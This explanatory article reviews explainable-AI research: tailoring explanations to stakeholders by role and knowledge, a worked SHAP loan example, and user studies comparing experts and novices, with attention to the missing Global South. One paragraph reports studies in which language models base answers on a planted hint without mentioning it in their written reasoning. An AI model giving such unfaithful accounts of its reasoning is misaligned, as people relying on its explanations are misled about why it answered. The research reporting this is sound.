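# AI explanations for users with different knowledge, and the under-representation of the Global South in explainability research

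## AI explanations and the people who receive them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods, and the research behind them, that aim to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, and a neural network can contain millions of them. Reading those numbers would not tell someone why a bank refused a loan. An explanation gives them something smaller to use, such as a ranked list of factors or a sentence about what would have changed the result. *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (Okolo, Dell and Vashistha, 2022) describes the purpose of XAI as equipping the people who design, develop, integrate and use AI systems to comprehend, trust and manage them.

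AI explanations go to people with different knowledge and different tasks, such as a developer looking for a fault, a nurse deciding whether to act on a warning, or a person whose loan application has just been rejected. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in the system's output, and researchers group them by role, knowledge or both. The nurse and the applicant are usually also lay users, people without training in AI. Because of these differences, much XAI research concerns tailoring, which means changing an explanation's content, detail, format or language to suit the person who receives it. Whether tailoring helps has to be tested, and researchers have tested explanations mostly on people in wealthy Western countries.

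### One decision or a whole model

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why one application failed. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs, such as which factors weigh most over the whole pool of applicants. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can be important globally but not in a given case, or the reverse. For example, a past bankruptcy might lead the model to reject the few applicants who have one, yet have little effect on an average over all applicants.

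Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that people without AI training may care mainly about one or a few predictions, while machine learning experts care more about a model's general behaviour. User studies focus heavily on local explanations, which cover individual predictions, rather than global ones, which cover general behaviour. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 69 studies with local explanations and four with only global ones.

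Readers sometimes mistake a local explanation, which covers a single case, for a general one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine lay people about a simulated application for a higher credit card limit. One explanation used curves to show how a single applicant's score would change as each feature varied. All nine assumed that the curves also applied to other applicants, which a local explanation does not guarantee.

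### The main forms

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. It is the most common form of explanation in healthcare user studies. The same review found it in 58 studies, example-based explanations in 14, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Two attribution methods recur throughout the literature. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

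LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that, for a credit-risk model, the two methods' overall top-ten lists shared 80% of their features, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reports only the leading factors could therefore list home ownership first or leave it out, depending on which method it uses.

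A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), a bank refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. Wachter and colleagues proposed this form of explanation for people subject to automated decisions, who might want to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again. None of this requires seeing the model's internals. A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, since it may involve something the person cannot alter.

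A system can also explain a decision by showing similar past applications and their outcomes. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that such cases are more accessible than charts and logical rules, which require numeracy and graph-reading skills that many lay users lack. The reader still has to work out which similarities mattered. A related technique, included in the taxonomy of *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), looks for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. These examples need not resemble the current application at all.

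A rule gives conditions under which the model always produces the same output. For example, a model might reject every application with debt above one level and income below another. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) uses this strict definition, which allows no exceptions. A decision tree arranges such conditions as a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree can serve as a global explanation, and one path through it as a local one.

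Language models also give reasons in writing. A chatbot produces a fluent paragraph when asked why it gave an answer, and many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before answering. This text does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts how models frequently base their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

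Written reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the answer, when the model needs the written steps to get the task right. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a comparison in which three models built for step-by-step reasoning were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although it used only one kind of hint and one exam-style benchmark. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a practical check that involves changing the factor given as decisive in the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if a written refusal gives the applicant's debt as the reason, somebody can lower the debt figure and rerun the application, though an applicant at home normally cannot.

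### A loan refusal, worked through

Suppose a bank's model scores applications on two features, income and debt, and the bank approves at 0.60 or above. One applicant gets 0.55. To divide that score between the features, SHAP needs to know what the model's output would be with a feature missing. The simplest convention fills the gap with a typical applicant's value, and the model then gives these scores:

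| Features known | Values in the calculation | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Typical income, typical debt | 0.50 |
| Income only | Applicant's income, typical debt | 0.70 |
| Debt only | Typical income, applicant's debt | 0.40 |
| Both | Applicant's income, applicant's debt | 0.55 |

The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

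where *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known. In words: add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how far the score moves when feature *i* arrives, and take the average. Two features allow two orders, so each gets a weight of one half.

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.70-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.55-0.40)=0.100+0.075=+0.175$$

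$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(0.40-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.55-0.70)=-0.050-0.075=-0.125$$

The two values sum to 0.05, the difference between 0.50 and 0.55. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy both local accuracy and two other conditions. A missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

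That uniqueness still leaves the choice of reference open. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution is relative to a reference, and that a different reference gives different numbers for the same model and the same person. Here the reference is a typical applicant, who scores 0.50 and would also fail. The attribution therefore explains why this applicant did slightly better than typical, which is an odd explanation to give someone the bank has just rejected. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an alternative for credit decisions, which is to compare the applicant with people who passed, divide the shortfall among the factors, and treat the factor with the largest share as the leading candidate for the stated reason.

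Consider what three people would want from this refusal.

The developer wants the attribution, the four scores behind it, and the same material for thousands of other applications. The four scores show that the applicant's income adds 0.20 when debt is typical but only 0.15 at the applicant's actual debt, a difference the two Shapley values hide. Explanations at this level can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The developer's explanation describes only the model, so it gives no evidence that debt causes default or that the bank ought to weigh debt this way.

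A loan officer with a queue of cases must decide whether to uphold this refusal or send it for review. A short explanation would be enough. It would give the score of 0.55 against the threshold of 0.60 and show that income counted in the applicant's favour and debt counted against. It might also include two or three similar past applicants and their repayment records. It would leave out the reference point, the interaction between income and debt, and any indication of how reliable the score is so close to the threshold.

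The counterfactual is probably the useful explanation for the applicant. With the same income and a typical level of debt, the score would have been 0.70 and the bank would have approved the loan. That score comes from the second row of the table and does not follow from the attribution. Adding back the 0.125 attributed to debt gives 0.675, because 0.125 is an average over two orders and the actual change is 0.15. The counterfactual also depends on the convention for missing values. Lundberg and Lee define a missing feature by averaging the model's predictions over its possible values. Under that definition, 0.70 would be a mean over many debt levels, and the score at any particular level could differ.

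The counterfactual also omits the role of income and does not give the smallest reduction in debt that would be enough. That reduction may leave the debt well above the typical level, since 0.70 is 0.10 above the threshold. The counterfactual holds only if the bank still uses the same model when the applicant returns, an assumption that *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) states explicitly.

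Advice from an explanation may also stop applying by the time the recipient has followed it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank whose lender advises her to reach $14,000. Saving $5,000 a year, she gets there at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the target can only help. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she has no way to check. The paper proposes a card, written for the particular recipient, that states the limits within which the advice holds.

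People fill gaps in explanations with guesses. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, four of the nine participants read the sign and size of a feature's attribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Seven assumed that whatever appeared in the counterfactual was the most important factor in the original decision. Showing all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these misreadings, and some participants took one chart as confirmation of their misreading of another. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these errors are, but these participants read the displayed information carefully and correctly, then drew conclusions it did not support.

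### What counts as a good result

Studies of explanations measure at least four things. Understanding is whether a person can correctly describe or predict what the system does. Satisfaction is whether the person finds the explanation clear and adequate. Trust is how willing the person is to depend on the system. Decision quality is whether the choices people make with the system's help are right.

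An explanation can improve one measure while worsening another. The usual concern is overreliance, in which users trust the AI more but make worse decisions because they accept its wrong outputs. Paterakis and colleagues summarise an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including incorrect ones.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Each participant saw some cases with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley attribution, in an identical layout. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60%. The version that did best on clarity was not one of those three. Confidence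 in one's own decision is not quite the same as trust in the system, but the results are a problem for any study that only asks people how they feel about an explanation.

### WEIRD and the Global South

Two easily confused labels describe who is missing from this research. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Psychologists coined it in 2010 for the societies that supply most participants in behavioural research, and XAI studies draw on the same societies. The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The term is only loosely geographical, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it.

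Japan and South Korea show why "non-WEIRD" and "Global South" are not interchangeable. Both countries are educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, so they fall outside WEIRD only because they are not Western, and neither is part of the Global South. An experiment in Tokyo or Seoul can help show whether culture changes what people want from an explanation. But it gives little evidence about a community health worker in rural India, a local person with brief medical training who provides basic care, and whose schooling, language and phone may all differ from what a designer had in mind.

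Both labels also describe countries, but explanations are given to individual people. A software engineer in Bengaluru lives in the Global South and may read a SHAP chart more easily than a retired teacher in Ohio. Okolo and colleagues searched for relevant papers using country names such as "India" and "Kenya" alongside terms such as "rural", "low-literate" and "novice technology users". Nationality, income, literacy and familiarity with computers often go together, but a study that varies only one of them does not test the effects of the others.

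## Frameworks that match explanations to roles and knowledge

A designer seldom knows every reader's schooling or computing experience, and so has to plan explanations for groups. Most proposals for grouping people start with their role, meaning what they do with the system or how its decisions affect them.

### Grouping people by role

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) defined six roles. Creators build or own the system, operators feed it data and receive its outputs, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, and data-subjects are those whose personal data went into training the model. Examiners audit or investigate the model.

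In their loan example, the operators are the staff who deal with applicants, and the executors are more senior employees who set the rules for turning a score into a decision. The operators only pass that decision on. The applicant is the decision-subject, past applicants are data-subjects, and a financial regulator is an examiner.

Tomsett and colleagues then work out what each role needs. They distinguish explanation, which gives the reasons for an output, from transparency, which is information about the system's internal workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both. Executors need explanations, but transparency will probably do little for them unless they also operate the system. Data-subjects never see an output, so only transparency can help them. An examiner looking into an old refusal also needs the system to reproduce the explanation it gave at the time, which may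 take substantial resources if the model has kept learning since. Some of these needs conflict. For example, the applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender worries that a well-informed applicant will game the system.

*Interpretable to Whom?* draws its roles from earlier literature and from its authors' discussions of scenarios, and presents the result as a first draft. In one case, the authors could not fully settle whether a doctor or a patient is the executor. The doctor uses a system's advice to choose among treatments and is responsible for the choice, but the patient has the final say.

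*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) ties knowledge to role even more closely. A bank teller has to know that the system expects a date of birth with the year first, while a software engineer has to know the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs. This works well for the knowledge a job requires, but it doesn't cover what else the teller knows.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define a system as explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its workings clear. By this definition, the same model can be explainable to one person but not to another. For example, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, is transparent to a specialist but may need charts for anyone else.

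Their review of roughly 400 contributions matches nine goals to audiences. For example, it links fairness to regulators and people affected by decisions, and transferability, the ability to reuse a model elsewhere, to domain experts and data scientists. It links informativeness to every audience and cites by far the most papers for it, but cites only one for privacy awareness. These citations reflect the goals XAI researchers stated, which may differ from what the audiences want. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides the field into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and observes that the first three write the great majority of the literature while users generally contribute nothing.

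### Why a job title predicts knowledge poorly

A role describes a person's responsibilities but doesn't reliably indicate what they know. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a category such as model "consumer" includes both doctors and patients, whose medical knowledge differs enormously. People in different roles may also want the same information, as when an auditor without a developer's training wants the same case-by-case detail as a developer. People can hold several roles at once, so a bank's data scientist who applies for a mortgage becomes a decision-subject who still knows statistics. Experience matters too, since a nurse who has used a warning system for three years knows things about it that a new colleague with the same title does not.

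Suresh and colleagues object to the alternative of grouping people by expertise, from novice to expert, because a single scale leaves out what people learn through practice and experience. They cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI but already understood from other clinical technology that its output would be imperfect.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. It reports that people with strong domain knowledge rely less on local explanations because they can often decide from the raw data.

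### Kinds of knowledge and where people hold them

Suresh and colleagues replace the single scale with a grid that crosses three kinds of knowledge with three contexts. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is skill with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience and from the values of a person's society. The contexts are machine learning, the domain that the data describes, and the "milieu", or wider physical and social setting.

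The grid below compares a data scientist who builds a health-screening app with a community health worker who uses it. The entries are illustrative, and real people would vary.

| Context and kind of knowledge | Data scientist | Community health worker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, formal | How models learn from data | Usually none |
| Machine learning, instrumental | Programming toolkits, SHAP charts | Usually none |
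| Machine learning, personal | A feel for results that look too good | Little at first |
| Health, formal | Little without medical training | Symptoms and treatments from a short course |
| Health, instrumental | Cleaning and coding patient records | Thermometer, register, referral forms |
| Health, personal | Little | Memories of past patients |
| Wider setting, formal | Depends on education | Depends on education |
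| Wider setting, instrumental | Everyday use of many AI products | Everyday use of a phone |
| Wider setting, personal | Customs of another place | Local language, who can afford the trip to a clinic |

The health worker is a novice on a scale of AI expertise, but the grid also recognizes knowledge that the worker has and the data scientist lacks, which can help in judging whether an output is right. For example, the app might rate a child as low-risk partly because the family lives near a clinic. The worker may know that the road floods every summer, which no explanation of the model would reveal.

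The worker also fits more than one of the categories that other schemes keep separate. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, which reuses the grid, assigns formal and instrumental knowledge of the domain to domain experts, and personal knowledge of the domain and the wider setting to people subject to decisions. A community health worker has some of the knowledge assigned to each group.

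The second half of the framework describes needs, which Suresh and colleagues deliberately do not tie to any role. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives, such as debugging a model, acting on its output or contesting a decision, and below those are five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. The health worker might do that task to decide whether to refer the child, and the data scientist might do it hundreds of times to find a fault. The worker's report about the road would also contribute to debugging, which is usually considered a developer's need.

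To test the framework, its authors coded 58 papers that discussed the users of explanations, with at least two authors coding each paper. Every cell of the grid appeared in more than one paper. This shows that the grid can describe the literature, but it is a fairly weak test, because a scheme can describe every paper and still lead to explanations that nobody understands. The coding also produced useful counts. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the wider setting in four. Only seven papers addressed contesting a decision.

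The grid also helps researchers recruit participants for experiments. Medical students could reasonably stand in for doctors in studies that depend on formal medical knowledge. Substitutes are harder to find for a study of loan explanations, because participants need experiences similar to those of real applicants.

### Aims that pull against each other

People with the same knowledge can want different things from AI. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, drew 29 aims from more than 100 publications and assigned them to five classes of stakeholder. Users want a usable system that they can trust to the right degree. Developers want to verify that it works, and affected parties want it to be fair. Deployers, who decide to bring a system into an organisation, want people to accept it and want to comply with the law. Regulators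 want someone to be accountable for mistakes.

Langer and colleagues distinguish the epistemic side of an aim, which is whether a person can judge if it has been met, from the substantial side, which is whether it has been met. An explanation can help with the epistemic side alone. For example, a rejected applicant may learn from an explanation that the decision was unfair, but the decision remains unfair until somebody changes it.

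An explanation that satisfies one party can also work against another's interests. In an experiment that Langer and colleagues describe, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced acceptance of it. A regulator might welcome that result, but the employer would not. The right amount of detail also depends on the task as well as the person. Technical detail may help an expert developer and confuse a beginner. Yet a beginner learning to use a system may want a full account, while an experienced user with work to finish may resent unnecessary detail.

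The same review shows how little such lists have been tested. For trust, it cites 67 sources that assert a benefit from XAI without investigating it. Of the 11 others that did investigate, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For informed consent, which matters to people subject to a system's decisions, it lists three sources, none of which tested for a benefit. When a publication did not say which stakeholders held an aim, Langer and colleagues chose the stakeholders using what they describe as mostly common sense.

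### From groups to formats

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) go further than most in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* by recommending particular formats. In their framework, a designer decides who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The explanation is for one of four groups: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Developers and validators generally get global explanations, and operators and subjects get local ones.

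The paper gives its advice on format twice, in a summary table and in the discussion around it, and the two differ.

| Format | Groups named in the summary table | Groups singled out in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as SHAP values | Developers | Developers, validators |
| Visuals, such as heatmaps | Developers, validators, operators | Operators, subjects |
| Text, such as written reasons | Validators, operators, subjects | Subjects, other non-technical readers |
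| Interactive tools for trying out changes | Operators, subjects | Developers, validators, skilled operators |

A designer working for loan applicants would therefore choose an interactive tool based on the table, but might well drop it after reading the discussion. Dhar and colleagues describe their pairings of methods with groups as starting points and leave empirical validation to future work.

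The paper's worked example shows another difficulty, which is that changing an explanation's format can alter its content. A hospital model predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and the explanation is for a clinician, who counts as an operator. The paper's table of methods lists SHAP as best suited to developers and validators, but the example uses it anyway and relies on presentation to make it accessible. The clinician gets a ranked chart whose top three factors are a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure, but the accompanying sentence replaces high blood pressure with multiple earlier readmissions. The case is invented, and the mismatch is probably a slip.

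### What the recommendations rest on

Some schemes do rest on evidence from the people they describe, though the evidence is best for the groups that need the least help. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied industry practitioners and found three roles (model builders, breakers and consumers) whose work on explanations changes as a project moves from planning to deployment. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews at organisations that use explanations. The main consumers of local explanations there were machine learning engineers and data scientists rather than end users, and they used the explanations to check models before release.

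*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) studied several types of stakeholder at two industrial plants and found that their requirements differed, at times substantially. But people's willingness to give up a transparent model for a better-performing one depended on the individual as well as the type, and for some types it also differed between the plants. This supports using roles as a first guess and then asking the actual users.

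Interviews and surveys of this kind can establish what people say they need, but showing that a heatmap helps an operator more than a sentence does takes an experiment that gives both formats to people with different knowledge. Such experiments exist, but they are a small part of the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of papers in the field test explainability with people at all.

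Newer systems still build on the same roles. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents software that rewrites one set of SHAP values for different audiences. For patients, it puts factors they can act on ahead of those with the highest scores. The paper reports better "audience fit" than simpler methods, based on automatic measures and assessments by language models. The language models' assessments are weak evidence that patients understand the explanations.

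None of the main schemes distinguishes recipients by language, literacy, income or country. The "Demographic" column in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* contains entries such as engineers, bankers and patients. Langer and colleagues mention age, personality and learning capacity. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes stakeholder groups from the engineering body IEEE that include bystanders and expert witnesses, but the IEEE also groups people by their relation to the system.

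The framework by Suresh and colleagues comes closest, because its category for the wider setting includes culture and lived experience. Designers could use this category to record that a user speaks Marathi or reads with difficulty, but nothing in the framework prompts them to. Its examples of formal knowledge about the wider setting are redlining (the denial of loans to whole neighbourhoods), gerrymandering and mass incarceration, all familiar subjects of American debate. Suresh and colleagues expect that such a broad category may eventually need to be divided.

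The omission affects the advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says that XAI struggles to serve several groups, including less-educated people and those with low digital literacy, and suggests that many of them may come to trust a system through experts they rely on or through using it themselves. In the four-group scheme of Dhar and colleagues, such people are mostly subjects, along with every other patient and customer. Text is the only format that both versions of the advice recommend for subjects, and speech is not among the four options.

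## Experiments comparing users with different expertise

Researchers can test whether knowledge changes how people read an explanation by showing the same explanations to people with different backgrounds. In *The Who in XAI*, one of the most detailed comparisons of this kind, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested 179 people in the United States, 96 with a background in AI and 83 without one.

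### Three robots, two audiences

The 96 participants with a background in AI were undergraduates taking an AI course at a large public university. The 83 without one were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone took a knowledge test, rated their own knowledge of programming and AI, and said whether they had taken an AI class. The researchers kept only students who did well on the test and claimed at least some knowledge of AI, and only crowd workers who claimed no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

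Participants imagined they were space explorers stuck in a protective dome on another planet. Their survival depended on robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. Participants watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. The same AI controlled all three robots, so they moved identically and differed only in their explanations. The "reasons" robot gave its reason for each move in everyday language. The "actions" robot only announced each move, as in "I will move right". The "numbers" robot displayed unlabeled numbers.

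The numbers were Q-values, the AI's estimates of how much future reward each available move would bring. The AI always picks the move with the highest Q-value, but the values do not show why it rates that move best, because the learning process does not keep that information. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were.

After watching the videos, participants ranked the robots, without ties, on five measures: how understandable the explanations were, how confident participants felt in the robot's ability, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after a failure. They also justified each ranking in writing. In the table below, "level" means that a statistical test found no clear difference.

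| Measure | Students with AI background | Participants without AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Confidence | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Second chance | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
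| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All three level |

The reasons robot ranked highest when both groups were combined. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the actions robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numbers robot. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reasons robot, but they disagreed about the other two. Participants without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the actions robot higher and about half their odds of ranking the numbers robot higher. The gap was widest on understandability, where the students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were nearly nine times those of the other group. The students still found the numbers robot harder to understand than the actions robot, but they judged it more intelligent.

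### Why both groups trusted the numbers

Ehsan and colleagues concluded from the written answers that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. All three robots used the same AI, and people could learn very little from the unlabelled Q-values.

The students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was running an algorithm. One student could not follow the numbers robot's method but could see that it was calculating something, and saw no sign that the actions robot was making decisions. Many students expected the numbers to help them predict the robot's behaviour or repair it later, and they connected this to their training: "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. They had already sat exams on this type of AI, but only a small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers estimated reward.

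Among participants without an AI background, some were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. Their faith in numbers was narrower than the students', affecting only their judgements of intelligence. They ranked the numbers robot last on the other four measures.

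The researchers had included the actions robot as a baseline that explained nothing, but this group also valued being able to check that it was doing what it said. They read its short, plain statements as a sign that the system was stable.

The written answers make it plausible that the two groups came to the same faith for different reasons, but the paper does not report how many people in each group gave each reason. The rankings also support the claim about students less firmly than the table suggests. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot's intelligence, but they did differ on the actions robot, which the students ranked lower. The students' rankings may therefore reflect a low opinion of the robot that gave no reasons as much as a high opinion of the one that showed its calculations.

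The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of learning about AI, because university students and crowd workers differ in other ways. Ehsan and colleagues mention familiarity with technology and everyday use of AI as possible confounds. Participants did not have to use the explanations for any task, so the results concern their impressions rather than their understanding or the quality of their decisions.

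The paper suggests several remedies but does not test them. A designer could put the numbers beneath a written reason, where readers can open them if they want. Training could include cases in which the numbers are wrong or gibberish. A lender could tell its staff about known gaps in a system. For example, a loan officer in South Asia who knew that the model was trained on North American data might overrule its rejection of a wealthy farmer with an unusual source of income.

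### Professionals misread explanations too

Working professionals might do better than students, who are still learning. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work, then built those problems into an exercise and watched 11 others work through it.

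The data came from the 1994 US census and recorded whether each person earned more than $50,000. Participants received a trained model, a short tutorial and one of two explanation tools. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect every curve directly. Five used SHAP with a model too complex to inspect this way.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who identified it |
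|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
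| Hard debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Nearly everyone recognised that a model from 1994 might be out of date, but the question had directed them to that problem. No more than four people found any of the faults hidden in the data. The altered ages, for example, made the predictions spike at 38, so anyone who trusted the chart would conclude that people's earnings jump at that age and then fall back.

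Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with the tutorials. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model even after they noticed something suspicious about it, or when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less.

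This is good evidence that professionals also misread explanations. But the research included no novices, so it does not show whether professionals misread them less often than other people. It also had no group working without the tools.

In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. A control group worked with ordinary code without an explanation tool. The others used either fixed charts, from a generalized additive model or SHAP, or an interactive toolkit from Microsoft or Google. Practitioners with the fixed charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

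The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for an answer that seems good enough. Its example uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and a practitioner has to say what change would reverse the prediction. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 would reverse it. Raising the age to 70 would not work for this passenger, who was travelling first class, but it seems plausible because the charts show lower survival among older passengers. A practitioner who settles for that answer may never check the fare.

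The interactive toolkits were meant to encourage more careful thought, but practitioners who used them still settled for inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort and found the tools less usable. In exploratory analyses, previous experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not prevent inaccurate answers. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical.

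The 2020 research suggested that experience offers some protection. The 2024 results weaken the case for this but don't quite contradict it, because experienced data scientists may be more cautious about deploying a suspicious model and still misread its charts.

Better instruction might help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) had ten machine learning practitioners use a new explanation tool for a practical task. Most answered the questions successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how likely each outcome is before considering a case's features). The paper argues that every such tool needs a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced practitioners. The data scientists in the 2020 research had tutorials and still misread the charts, so having a tutorial is not enough.

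The same interviews cast doubt on matching one format to each role. The researchers wanted to learn which format practitioners preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to be able to switch between them.

### Ten novices and ten experts

The most recent direct comparison, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It studied 10 novices and 10 experts using DashAI, a program for building machine learning models without writing code. The researchers work at Chilean institutions but do not state where they recruited participants or how they decided who was an expert.

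After watching a demonstration video, participants produced and interpreted three types of chart explaining a model that classified a company's customers. The first showed how the prediction changed with a single feature. The second ranked the features by how much worse the model performed when the program shuffled each one's values. The third used SHAP to explain a single prediction.

Success rates on the tasks ranged from 80% to 100%. On the interpretation tasks, however, participants succeeded if they got the explanation on screen and interpreted it aloud, whether or not their interpretation was correct. These rates therefore measure the software's usability more than participants' understanding.

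Novices rated the explanations more favourably and trusted the system more readily. Experts more often found the explanations incomplete or short on detail, which fits the AI students' wish for material they could use to diagnose the robot. But the difference in satisfaction missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.082), meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 8.2% of the time if the groups were really the same.

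With groups of ten, even a big difference may not be statistically significant. If nine novices and four experts had said they were satisfied, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06. A study of this size can uncover usability problems and complaints worth following up, but it cannot establish that novices in general are easier to satisfy. The lack of a significant difference is also not evidence that the groups are alike.

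### Knowledge of the subject

Knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject it is applied to, such as loans or medicine. Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) studied subject knowledge by comparing two tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, a subject many feel they know something about. In the other, they predicted what kind of forest covers a piece of land, which few people know much about. The paper tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things.

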